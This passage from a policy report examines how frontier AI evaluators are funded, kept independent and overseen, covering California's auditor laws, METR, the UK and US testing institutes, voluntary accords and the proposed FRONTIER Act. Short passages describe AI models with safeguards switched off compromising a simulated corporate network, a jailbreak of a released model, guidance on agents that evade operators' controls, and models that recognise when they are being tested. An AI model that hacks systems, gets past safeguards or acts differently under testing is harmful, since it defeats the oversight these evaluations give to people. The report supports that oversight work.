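| An industry levy | Steady money that no single company controls | Companies control the pool together | Regular checks of every large developer |
| Public funds | Accountable to voters; evaluators need no commercial clients | Budget cuts, political pressure and low salaries | Security-sensitive tests and rechecks |
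| Insurers | They lose money if they misjudge a risk | They may ignore harms they don't cover or could never afford | Common, measurable losses |

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for Faculty's work, and justified this by the work's "importance and urgency". It also said that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. That is the right long-term goal, and Anthropic could start moving toward it now by giving the money to a third party that chooses the evaluator.

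A levy could be small. If three developers each had $40 billion in annual revenue, a levy of 0.05% would raise $60 million a year. That is nearly as much as METR's commitments, and it would come in every year. Who governs the pool matters more than the rate, because a board of AI executives could favour lenient evaluators just as a single company can.

Insurers have long been involved in safety inspection. Koivula and Tlaie describe how a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that inspected and insured steam boilers. It grew into TÜV, whose inspectors now check products from cars to medical devices. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous, but insurers have no such record of AI catastrophes to learn from. The largest catastrophes could also bankrupt an insurer before it paid every claim,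 so it has little reason to investigate the worst risks closely.

A levy with independent assignment of evaluators seems best for regular checks of the largest developers, because it is closest to what worked in Gujarat. Philanthropy would still be useful for work outside that system, including criticism of it.

### How California will recognise evaluators

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on evaluators on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the state designate auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations". The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules, the criteria, and the procedures for suspending or removing an organisation. It must at least consider whether an applicant has sound methods, enough technical staff, controls on conflicts of interest, and independence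 from the company it assesses.

A designated organisation may accept market-rate payment from a company it evaluates, but not on terms that depend on the result. This prevents the company from paying only for a pass, but the company can still hire a different evaluator next year. The law also does not require any developer to hire a designated organisation or undergo an audit.

An earlier version of the bill gave developers a reason to volunteer for certification. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a designated body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured party proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence in such a lawsuit. Dropping the presumption was probably wise, because that much legal protection would have encouraged companies to look for the most lenient certifier, but it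 also removed much of their incentive to hire one.

The second law creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law must register first, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). That definition probably excludes much of today's testing of what models can do. Registered auditors must tell the company in writing what they could not assess and where they lacked evidence or access. They must keep their records for ten years and may not punish employees who report the auditor's violations. The audit report goes to the company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

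The independence rules cover several of the problems described above:

- An auditor may not have a business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count by itself, but selling the company's products through a joint business probably would.
- Auditors may not check systems that they helped to design or run.
- Someone who had significant responsibility for the audited work as a company employee must wait 12 months before auditing it.
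- People may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are auditing it.

The last rule is weak because the final text lets auditors apply for a job at the company as soon as they finish auditing it. Earlier versions would have barred them from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead of the law's list.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the two bills, though OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement. The office of Senator McNerney, SB 813's author, says California is taking the lead with the law because the federal government is unable or unwilling to. Freedman argues that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on large AI companies for revenue could start "rubber-stamping stuff". His organisation, Fathom, proposed this kind of scheme in 2025 and helped to draft a federal version, so he is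 promoting its idea, but Gujarat's experience supports his concern.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405 as "premature". According to Citizen Portal, its representative told legislators that the field lacked objective standards, and that a registry without them would encourage audits of questionable quality. The head of the Transparency Coalition, who supported the bill, compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses rely on. The Chamber's objection still applies to the final registry, because auditors must follow widely recognised standards only where suitable ones exist, and they register by describing their own methods, without taking a test of competence. Designation under SB 813 could provide that test if the agency sets demanding criteria. Kokotajlo has a more basic objection. He wants the law to require outside evaluations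 and specify how extensive they should be, which neither statute does.

### Five questions to ask about an evaluator

Readers can use an evaluator's published policy and record to judge its independence. METR, whose disclosures are unusually frank, does well on financial independence but less well on access and personal ties.

1. Who pays, in cash or in kind? METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments or model evaluations. It does accept model access and free usage from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR acknowledged that such benefits encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies".
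2. Can it work without an invitation? Sometimes. METR lists 15 reports on particular models, and 12 of them were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. METR can also test American models once they are on sale, but needs the companies' permission to examine internal ones.
3. Who controls the methods and conclusions? METR says it has autonomy over its research methods. Companies have still been able to redact confidential evidence, so a reader should check each report for what they removed.
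4. How close are its staff to the company? METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and some people on the project covered by the disclosure had close personal relationships with company employees. Its recent conflict-of-interest policy balances "required skills and potential bias", which leaves a lot to METR's judgement.
5. Has it criticised a company and still been able to work there? Yes, at Anthropic, which hosted METR's study of its research speed months after METR had criticised its February 2026 risk report. This is good evidence that METR will publish unwelcome conclusions, though another company might not have invited it back.

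## Government testing institutes and their work across borders

A government testing institute doesn't need fees from AI companies, so it avoids the commercial pressure that private evaluators face. But it depends on politicians, and in most countries it still needs a company's permission to examine an unreleased model.

One advantage of a public institute is that its staff can work with intelligence agencies, which know how attackers operate and how well organisations defend themselves. In November the US congressman Josh Gottheimer argued that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. An institute can also advise ministers directly. In a letter published on 30 November, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned the prime minister that AI could greatly accelerate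 its own development in 2027, and that nobody had reliable evidence that existing safeguards would control much more powerful systems. The institute acknowledged that this was conjecture and that much of its data came from developers' own estimates (Inc. Russia, 2026).

Testing across companies is less distinctive, since METR has already examined internal models from four developers.

Institutes usually lack legal powers and competitive salaries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and attracting skilled staff despite paying less than companies do. But they point out that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model.

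### One test, from access to publication

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether OpenAI's models could break into a well-designed company network. OpenAI voluntarily gave AISI access to a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off.

AISI had spent five months building the simulated network, called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the US security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helped to review its security. Unlike earlier AISI tests, Zero Energy had no planted route for the attacker, so a model had to find its own.

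Each model started without a login on a computer connected to the network. It had to recover the scrambled password of the research division's main administrator account, which would give it control of that division's Windows computers. It had no internet access and no instructions beyond the goal. The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

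| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed; an unrelated fault stopped a twelfth | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | — | — |

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence of reliability under these conditions, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of achieving this.

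The conditions were easier than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they didn't have to break in from outside. No human defenders were watching, an important Windows protection was off, and the computers lacked the latest security patches. The result therefore shows what the models can do once inside a small, unattended network, but it is little evidence of what they could do against a company with a good security team. AISI still believes the models can do more than it observed, since better tools or human guidance could improve their results.

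The NCSC then concluded that it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British business networks without human help, given the security practices it commonly sees. A private evaluator could hardly have reached this conclusion with the same authority. The NCSC told organisations to patch vulnerabilities within hours and to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

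AISI published its findings on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI released the model, and the prime minister saw them before publication, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said the public version had stricter safeguards. Reports like this should give the date the developer received the results, so that readers can tell whether it had them in time to decide on the release.

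### How three institutes compare

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. In May it began working with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump ordered officials to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". Its budget is about one-eighth of AISI's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the source of the budget figure below.

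| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Research and testing on advanced AI, within the UK's science department | Testing and guidance, within the US Commerce Department | Enforcing EU rules on general-purpose models, including by testing them |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Very small; no permanent head | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work |
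| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million | No separate testing figure; about €9 million tendered in 2025 for outside technical help |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can demand information and access |
| Publication | Frequent test reports | Guidance, but no recent test reports | No general duty to publish test results |

The EU AI Office can use its powers if a developer's own information is insufficient, or to investigate a serious risk. Unlike AISI, a testing organisation with no regulatory powers, the Office is a regulator that can also test models. Legal access is only useful to an institute whose staff can find what a developer missed, so the Office would gain a lot from AISI's skills. AISI would also gain a lot from the Office's powers.

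### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary government scrutiny of models before release. The text in White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out four parts:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities.
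2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. Mondaq's commentary suggests that participation may still be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. According to Mondaq, an earlier plan had allowed 90 days for review.

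Outsiders know little about how the government has used the order. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that officials had finalised the detailed framework by early August but planned to show it only to participating companies. Even US allies outside the process would not see it. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that neither the government nor a company has to publish a result or disclose that a review took place. Altman did disclose that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". The NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

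The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The paper recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities and don't rely on money from the developers they would assess. This would take longer and cost more, but it seems a sensible way to check classified work.

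The order also does little to address an earlier criticism. In April, Transformer complained that OpenAI was "grading its own homework" on GPT-5.5, because AISI could not verify the final safeguards. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. That may well have been true, but the public had only the company's word for it, and OpenAI alone decided whether to release the model.

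The June order covers what models can do but doesn't mention testing their safeguards. The secret framework might cover this, but the developer would still make the release decision. As a partial remedy, any developer that changes its safeguards after a failed test could return the final version to the same testers before launch. AISI found its jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in hours, so even a few days of retesting could be informative. Gottheimer's bill, introduced in November, would go further and make government reviews mandatory.

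### How government testing fails

An institute that relies on voluntary access can lose it at short notice. Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter to Parliament from AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, saying that Anthropic had not given access to any organisation outside the United States.

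Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. An official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) adds that Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. AISI regained access after 17 days.

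A government can reasonably want time to protect its own systems from a powerful hacking tool, but a 17-day wait is long when evaluators may get less than a week before a release, as SecureBio did with GPT-6 Astra. A written agreement could let both governments test at the same time, or at least limit how long one can make the other wait.

An institute can also lose its independence or stop reporting publicly when politicians change its mandate. CAISI lost two directors in 2026, one within days of his appointment, and stopped publishing test reports. In August, Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring the centre more money.

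CAISI still publishes some material. In October it released guidance with the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA on preparing for incidents in which AI agents evade their operators' controls (National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026)). But advice to companies cannot replace published findings about whether particular models are dangerous.

Even an excellent test may not affect a release if the developer gets the findings after launch. An institute should therefore agree on a date for preliminary findings before it starts testing, and send them to the developer and the responsible minister even if the full report will take months.

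Duplicate tests waste time that institutes could spend on neglected risks. If three institutes check the same model for the same hacking skills, the developer's engineers also have to answer the same questions three times. Some repetition is still worthwhile, because a second team might notice an error like Zero Energy's faulty router. One institute could lead on each risk, and another could repeat a sample of its runs.

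### What joint tests have found

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies similar to AISI. Many cooperate through a network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator.

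The network's first joint exercise, in 2024, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on several languages, and on whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. Small differences between the institutes' methods affected the results.

In a second exercise, testers gave two models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered five areas, including violent crime, privacy and jailbreaks. Safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. Some of the variation could have come from the tests themselves, because automated graders and human reviewers did not always agree, and a literal translation can lose what makes a request harmful.

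The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. The institutes focused on how to run such tests rather than ranking the models.

These exercises improved the institutes' methods, but they did not give any government a verdict on an unreleased model. For that, governments would need to accept each other's test results, a practice called mutual recognition. It would require:

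- The same model. Both institutes must know exactly which checkpoint, safeguards and tools the other tested.
- Compatible methods. Several institutes already use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, but they would also have to agree on spending limits and scoring.
- Evidence of competence. US and EU medicines regulators accept each other's factory inspections, but only after years of assessing each other's inspectors. AI institutes could start by repeating a sample of each other's tests.
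- Access to the records. An institute that relies on another's result needs to see transcripts and known faults, under rules that protect secrets.
- A tolerance for disagreement. Suppose one institute sees 12 successes in 12 runs and another sees eight. If their methods were equivalent, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about 9% of the time.

The NSA's classified tests would be especially hard to recognise abroad, since few other governments could inspect them.

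### What the Singapore Consensus agrees on

Researchers can agree on what to study more easily than governments can on whose tests to trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of a meeting in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its steering committee included Dawn Song and Stuart Russell from the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Xue Lan from Chinese research institutions. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei also contributed.

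The contributors organised the research into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and making society more resilient when prevention fails. They added the fourth area in 2026 because misuse and malfunctions were increasing. Their priorities include:

- tests that still work when a model recognises that it is being tested
- safeguards that survive when people modify a downloadable model
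- ways to check oversight that companies have delegated to other AI systems
- faster repair of software vulnerabilities, and shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents.

People from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes and the EU AI Office took part, but nobody from CAISI is listed as a contributor. Everyone contributed in a personal capacity, so the agreement does not commit any government or company to fund the research or share its findings. According to the document, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. More research would not fix that part of the problem, because developers need stronger reasons to use the methods they already have.

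### Whether one strong institute would do more

There is a good case for spending the money on one strong national institute instead of a wide network. Zero Energy needed months of specialist work and close contact with an intelligence agency, while the network's joint exercises mostly taught institutes how to compare results. Developers who worry about leaks are also unlikely to give their most dangerous models to ten governments before release.

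The September dispute exposed the weakness of that approach. AISI is probably the strongest public tester in the world, but the most advanced developers are American, and AISI lost access to their new models when the US government asked the developers to wait. CAISI has the best claim to test those models, but its budget is one-eighth of AISI's. Giving CAISI more money and protecting its right to publish would probably do more for safety than creating several more small institutes.

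A network could still get more use out of expensive tests. At the median costs, all 23 successful Zero Energy runs cost roughly $7,000, which is little compared with the cost of five months of development. Each institute could build one demanding test and lend it to trusted partners, which would pay little more than the cost of running it. Smaller members could contribute tests in languages that British and American teams don't speak, and in return receive results on models that no developer would send them.

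## Voluntary accords, a self-regulatory body or law

A public institute that tests AI systems needs developers to cooperate, and in most countries they can refuse. There are three main ways to make refusal harder. Companies can sign a voluntary accord promising to cooperate. They can submit to a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members under government oversight. Or legislators can pass a law requiring cooperation.

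| | Voluntary accord | Self-regulatory organisation | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The companies, often with a government as host | The organisation, with a regulator's approval | Legislators, then an agency that fills in the details |
| Who checks | An auditor the company picks, if anyone | The organisation's own examiners | A regulator, or auditors it licenses |
| What happens on breach | Bad publicity; perhaps a lawsuit over false statements | Fines, suspension or expulsion, which hurt only if companies must belong in order to trade | Fines, court orders, restrictions on a model |
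| How fast the rules can change | Overnight, in either direction | Months | Months for an agency's rules, often years for a statute |

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Six executives signed the one-page Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, whose companies are two of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, attended but did not sign.

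The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
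2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, and receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders.

The layers make sense together, but the Accord is not legally enforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company therefore chooses its auditor and negotiates what the auditor sees, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the result.

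The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House announced some on 3 December after officials met the companies (CNA, 2026). The strength of the wording varies.

| Date | What the companies will do | How the White House put it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | They "agreed" to |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | They "agreed" to |
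| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | They "committed" to |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | They "will aim to" |

The order is awkward because each company will hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The board committee will meet within about a month of the hiring, and even a limited audit takes weeks to a few months, so the first meeting can review plans but probably not findings. A second meeting in the summer would be a better test, but nobody has announced a date for one.

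The government body following the Accord is the Super Intelligence Force, an interagency task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael of the defence department; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), they have 120 days to consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organisations and write a report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report is due in February 2027, soon after the last of the Accord's milestones, so it could list which companies met them. Such a list would cost the government almost nothing and would put more pressure on the companies than the Accord does now.

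The Force coordinates agencies that already have their own powers. The FTC, for example, can sue companies that deceive consumers, so a signatory that falsely advertised a thorough audit could face a case even though the Accord is not binding. But a president can dissolve a task force as quickly as he created it. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day in office in January 2025, then set up a voluntary review of new models 17 months later. A company planning its safety spending for the next five years cannot rely on rules that change this quickly.

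### What became of earlier promises

The Accord is at least the third set of promises of this kind. In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven AI companies to make eight commitments, including testing by outsiders, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on their models' limits. Nine more companies joined over the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies' disclosures using a detailed scheme based on the commitments.

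The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the study measures public evidence of compliance rather than compliance itself. The public can't easily tell the two apart, though, because outsiders can't see precautions that a company doesn't disclose.

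The second set came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework was to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 had published one. Some were late. xAI, for example, produced a draft in time and promised a final version within three months, but didn't publish it until August.

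*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve documents against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a framework that combined the best parts of all twelve would have reached only 52%. The low scores suggest that a company could easily keep its promise to publish a framework by publishing a weak one. They don't show that any company broke its word, because the criteria are much stricter than anything the companies promised in Seoul.

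All six of the Accord's signatories were among the twelve companies that published. Given that record, most of them will probably hire an auditor by the deadline or soon after, since anyone can check whether they did. Things outsiders can't see are more doubtful, such as how much the auditor gets to examine and whether the company acts on the findings, so the next set of milestones should address them. For example, each company could publish its auditor's terms of access and a dated list of the auditor's recommendations with its response to each.

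### A standards body modelled on Wall Street's

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Under his plan:

1. The body sets thresholds on a group of benchmarks and updates them regularly. A model that passes them counts as frontier-class, whatever country it comes from and whether or not the public can download it. Models from start-ups or universities that fall below the thresholds are exempt.
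2. Developers voluntarily share frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. The body tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is at stake.
3. The body replaces outdated tests, perhaps every quarter. At first it designs them in consultation with developers. Later it builds its own secret tests, so that developers cannot tune their models to pass.
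4. Once the procedure has proved effective, passing it becomes a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States.

The self-regulatory body would get most of its money from industry, because it would need to pay for expensive computing and compete for skilled staff. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

The plan would improve on current practice by allowing more time for evaluation. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, just over the 20 described as often necessary in the evaluators' own standard and far more than the four SecureBio got with GPT-6 Astra. But "up to 30 days" doesn't guarantee the minimum that evaluators need. The plan also leaves out internal deployment. A benchmark threshold tracks ability better than one based on computing power, but the body can apply it only after someone has tested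 the model, and a developer would be the first to know the result.

With few exceptions, a firm that sells securities to the American public must belong to FINRA. FINRA writes rules for more than 3,000 firms, examines their records, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve FINRA's rules, which can take up to 240 days. The SEC also hears appeals against FINRA's penalties. Members' fees provide most of FINRA's income, but people from outside the industry outnumber insiders on its board.

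FINRA's record gives some support to the fear of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve those it regulates. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did found new ones in the industry within a year. A tougher regulator could have kept more of them out. But the study was possible only because FINRA makes firms disclose misconduct and publishes the records, and nothing comparable exists for AI companies.

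FINRA has also missed large frauds. A review commissioned by its board found in 2009 that staff had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud years before it collapsed, but had doubted that his products fell within their remit. Bernard Madoff, who ran an even larger fraud, had once sat on the board of FINRA's predecessor. That looks like capture, but government regulators can fail in the same way. The SEC also failed to stop Madoff, despite repeated tips.

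Capture would be a bigger danger for an AI body than for FINRA because there are so few AI companies. No single brokerage matters much to FINRA's budget, but if six developers paid equal shares, each would provide a sixth of the AI body's income, and a threat by one of them to leave would be serious. Congress could reduce the danger by fixing the levy in law and giving outsiders a majority on the board. It should also keep companies' executives from seeing competitors' test results, partly for antitrust reasons.

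Forcing companies to comply requires a statute in any case. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body was exercising government power. An AI standards body that could keep a model off the market would likely need a government agency to confirm its decisions too. Hassabis's plan therefore starts as a voluntary accord and ends as a law, which leaves time in between to find out which tests work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a standards body without the government oversight that gives FINRA's rules force.

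### What existing laws can do

The European Union already has many of the powers that the Accord lacks. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, the Commission can:

- demand documents and information from a developer
- evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so
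- require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or remove it from the EU market
- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.2 billion. Developers that refuse to sign the EU's code of practice, as Meta did in 2025, still have to obey the Act and show in another way that they comply.

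The Act applies mainly to models that a developer places on the EU market, so a model that only the developer's staff use may fall outside it. The Commission has also had only four months to practise using its powers under the Act.

American states have acted piecemeal. California and New York require transparency and incident reports. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which will require safety audits from 2028. That is at least thirteen months away, and in thirteen months AI's time horizon would double about three times if each doubling takes four months. California's new laws on auditors do not require developers to hire one.

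### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It divides developers into three tiers by size, and each tier also has the duties of the tier above it in the table. The amounts are totals over three years.

| Tier | Who belongs | Main duties |
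|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year to check that it does |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |

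A company with a weak framework could pass a yearly audit just by following it, but the verifier has to judge whether the company's precautions are adequate, including for models that only its staff use. The verifier must report at least every six months. The report goes to the company and the Commerce Department on the same day, so managers cannot tone it down first.

The company then has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will change, and the verifier has seven days to judge whether those changes are enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy. If officials consider the redactions too broad, the Commerce Department reviews them. The department can also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

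A company that breaks these rules could pay up to $1 million per day for each violation, and the Attorney General could ask a court to order it to comply. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The bill is stronger than anything the Accord's signatories have promised, but several details would weaken it:

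- The test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $100 billion. A developer that credibly forecast $200 billion in benefits could argue that the risk was acceptable. Verifiers would need a limit on the risk itself.
- Officials may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, equally dangerous models will need less computing power, and only Congress could bring them under the law.
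- Developers still choose their verifiers. The bill bars payment that depends on an auditor's findings and requires verifiers to show independence from the AI industry, but Gujarat's experience suggests that this may not be enough while the company does the hiring.
- Verifiers are immune from lawsuits over catastrophes except for wilful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone. They can lose their licences if they approve unsafe models, which is a real threat, but it comes after the harm.

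The bill would also take effect slowly. If it became law in March 2027 and the Commerce Department took the full 180 days allowed to write the licensing rules, very large developers would not need a verifier until about the end of August 2028, even if the department licensed the first one immediately.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal law. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help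 build their successors with little human involvement.

The current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that some sceptical Republicans might help, but that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. A law stronger than the Accord would therefore probably need either his consent or many Republicans to vote against him.

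Some of the companies say they want a law. On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation that would require companies to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. It would also require independent tests and give the government power to block unsafe models. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), AI safety experts argued that even these measures would not stop the most dangerous advances. A rival bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would create a new federal department and ban AI that surpasses people across most fields.

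### Objections to binding rules

Opponents of binding rules often argue that such rules protect large companies from smaller competitors, because start-ups find the paperwork harder to afford. Ferguson's remark about "moat-digging" was a version of this argument. The worry is reasonable, but a law can limit its duties to companies that can pay. The FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits only of developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Three audits at $1 million each would add about 0.3% to that minimum. The objection applies more strongly to self-regulation, because the largest companies would help design the tests that newcomers have to pass.

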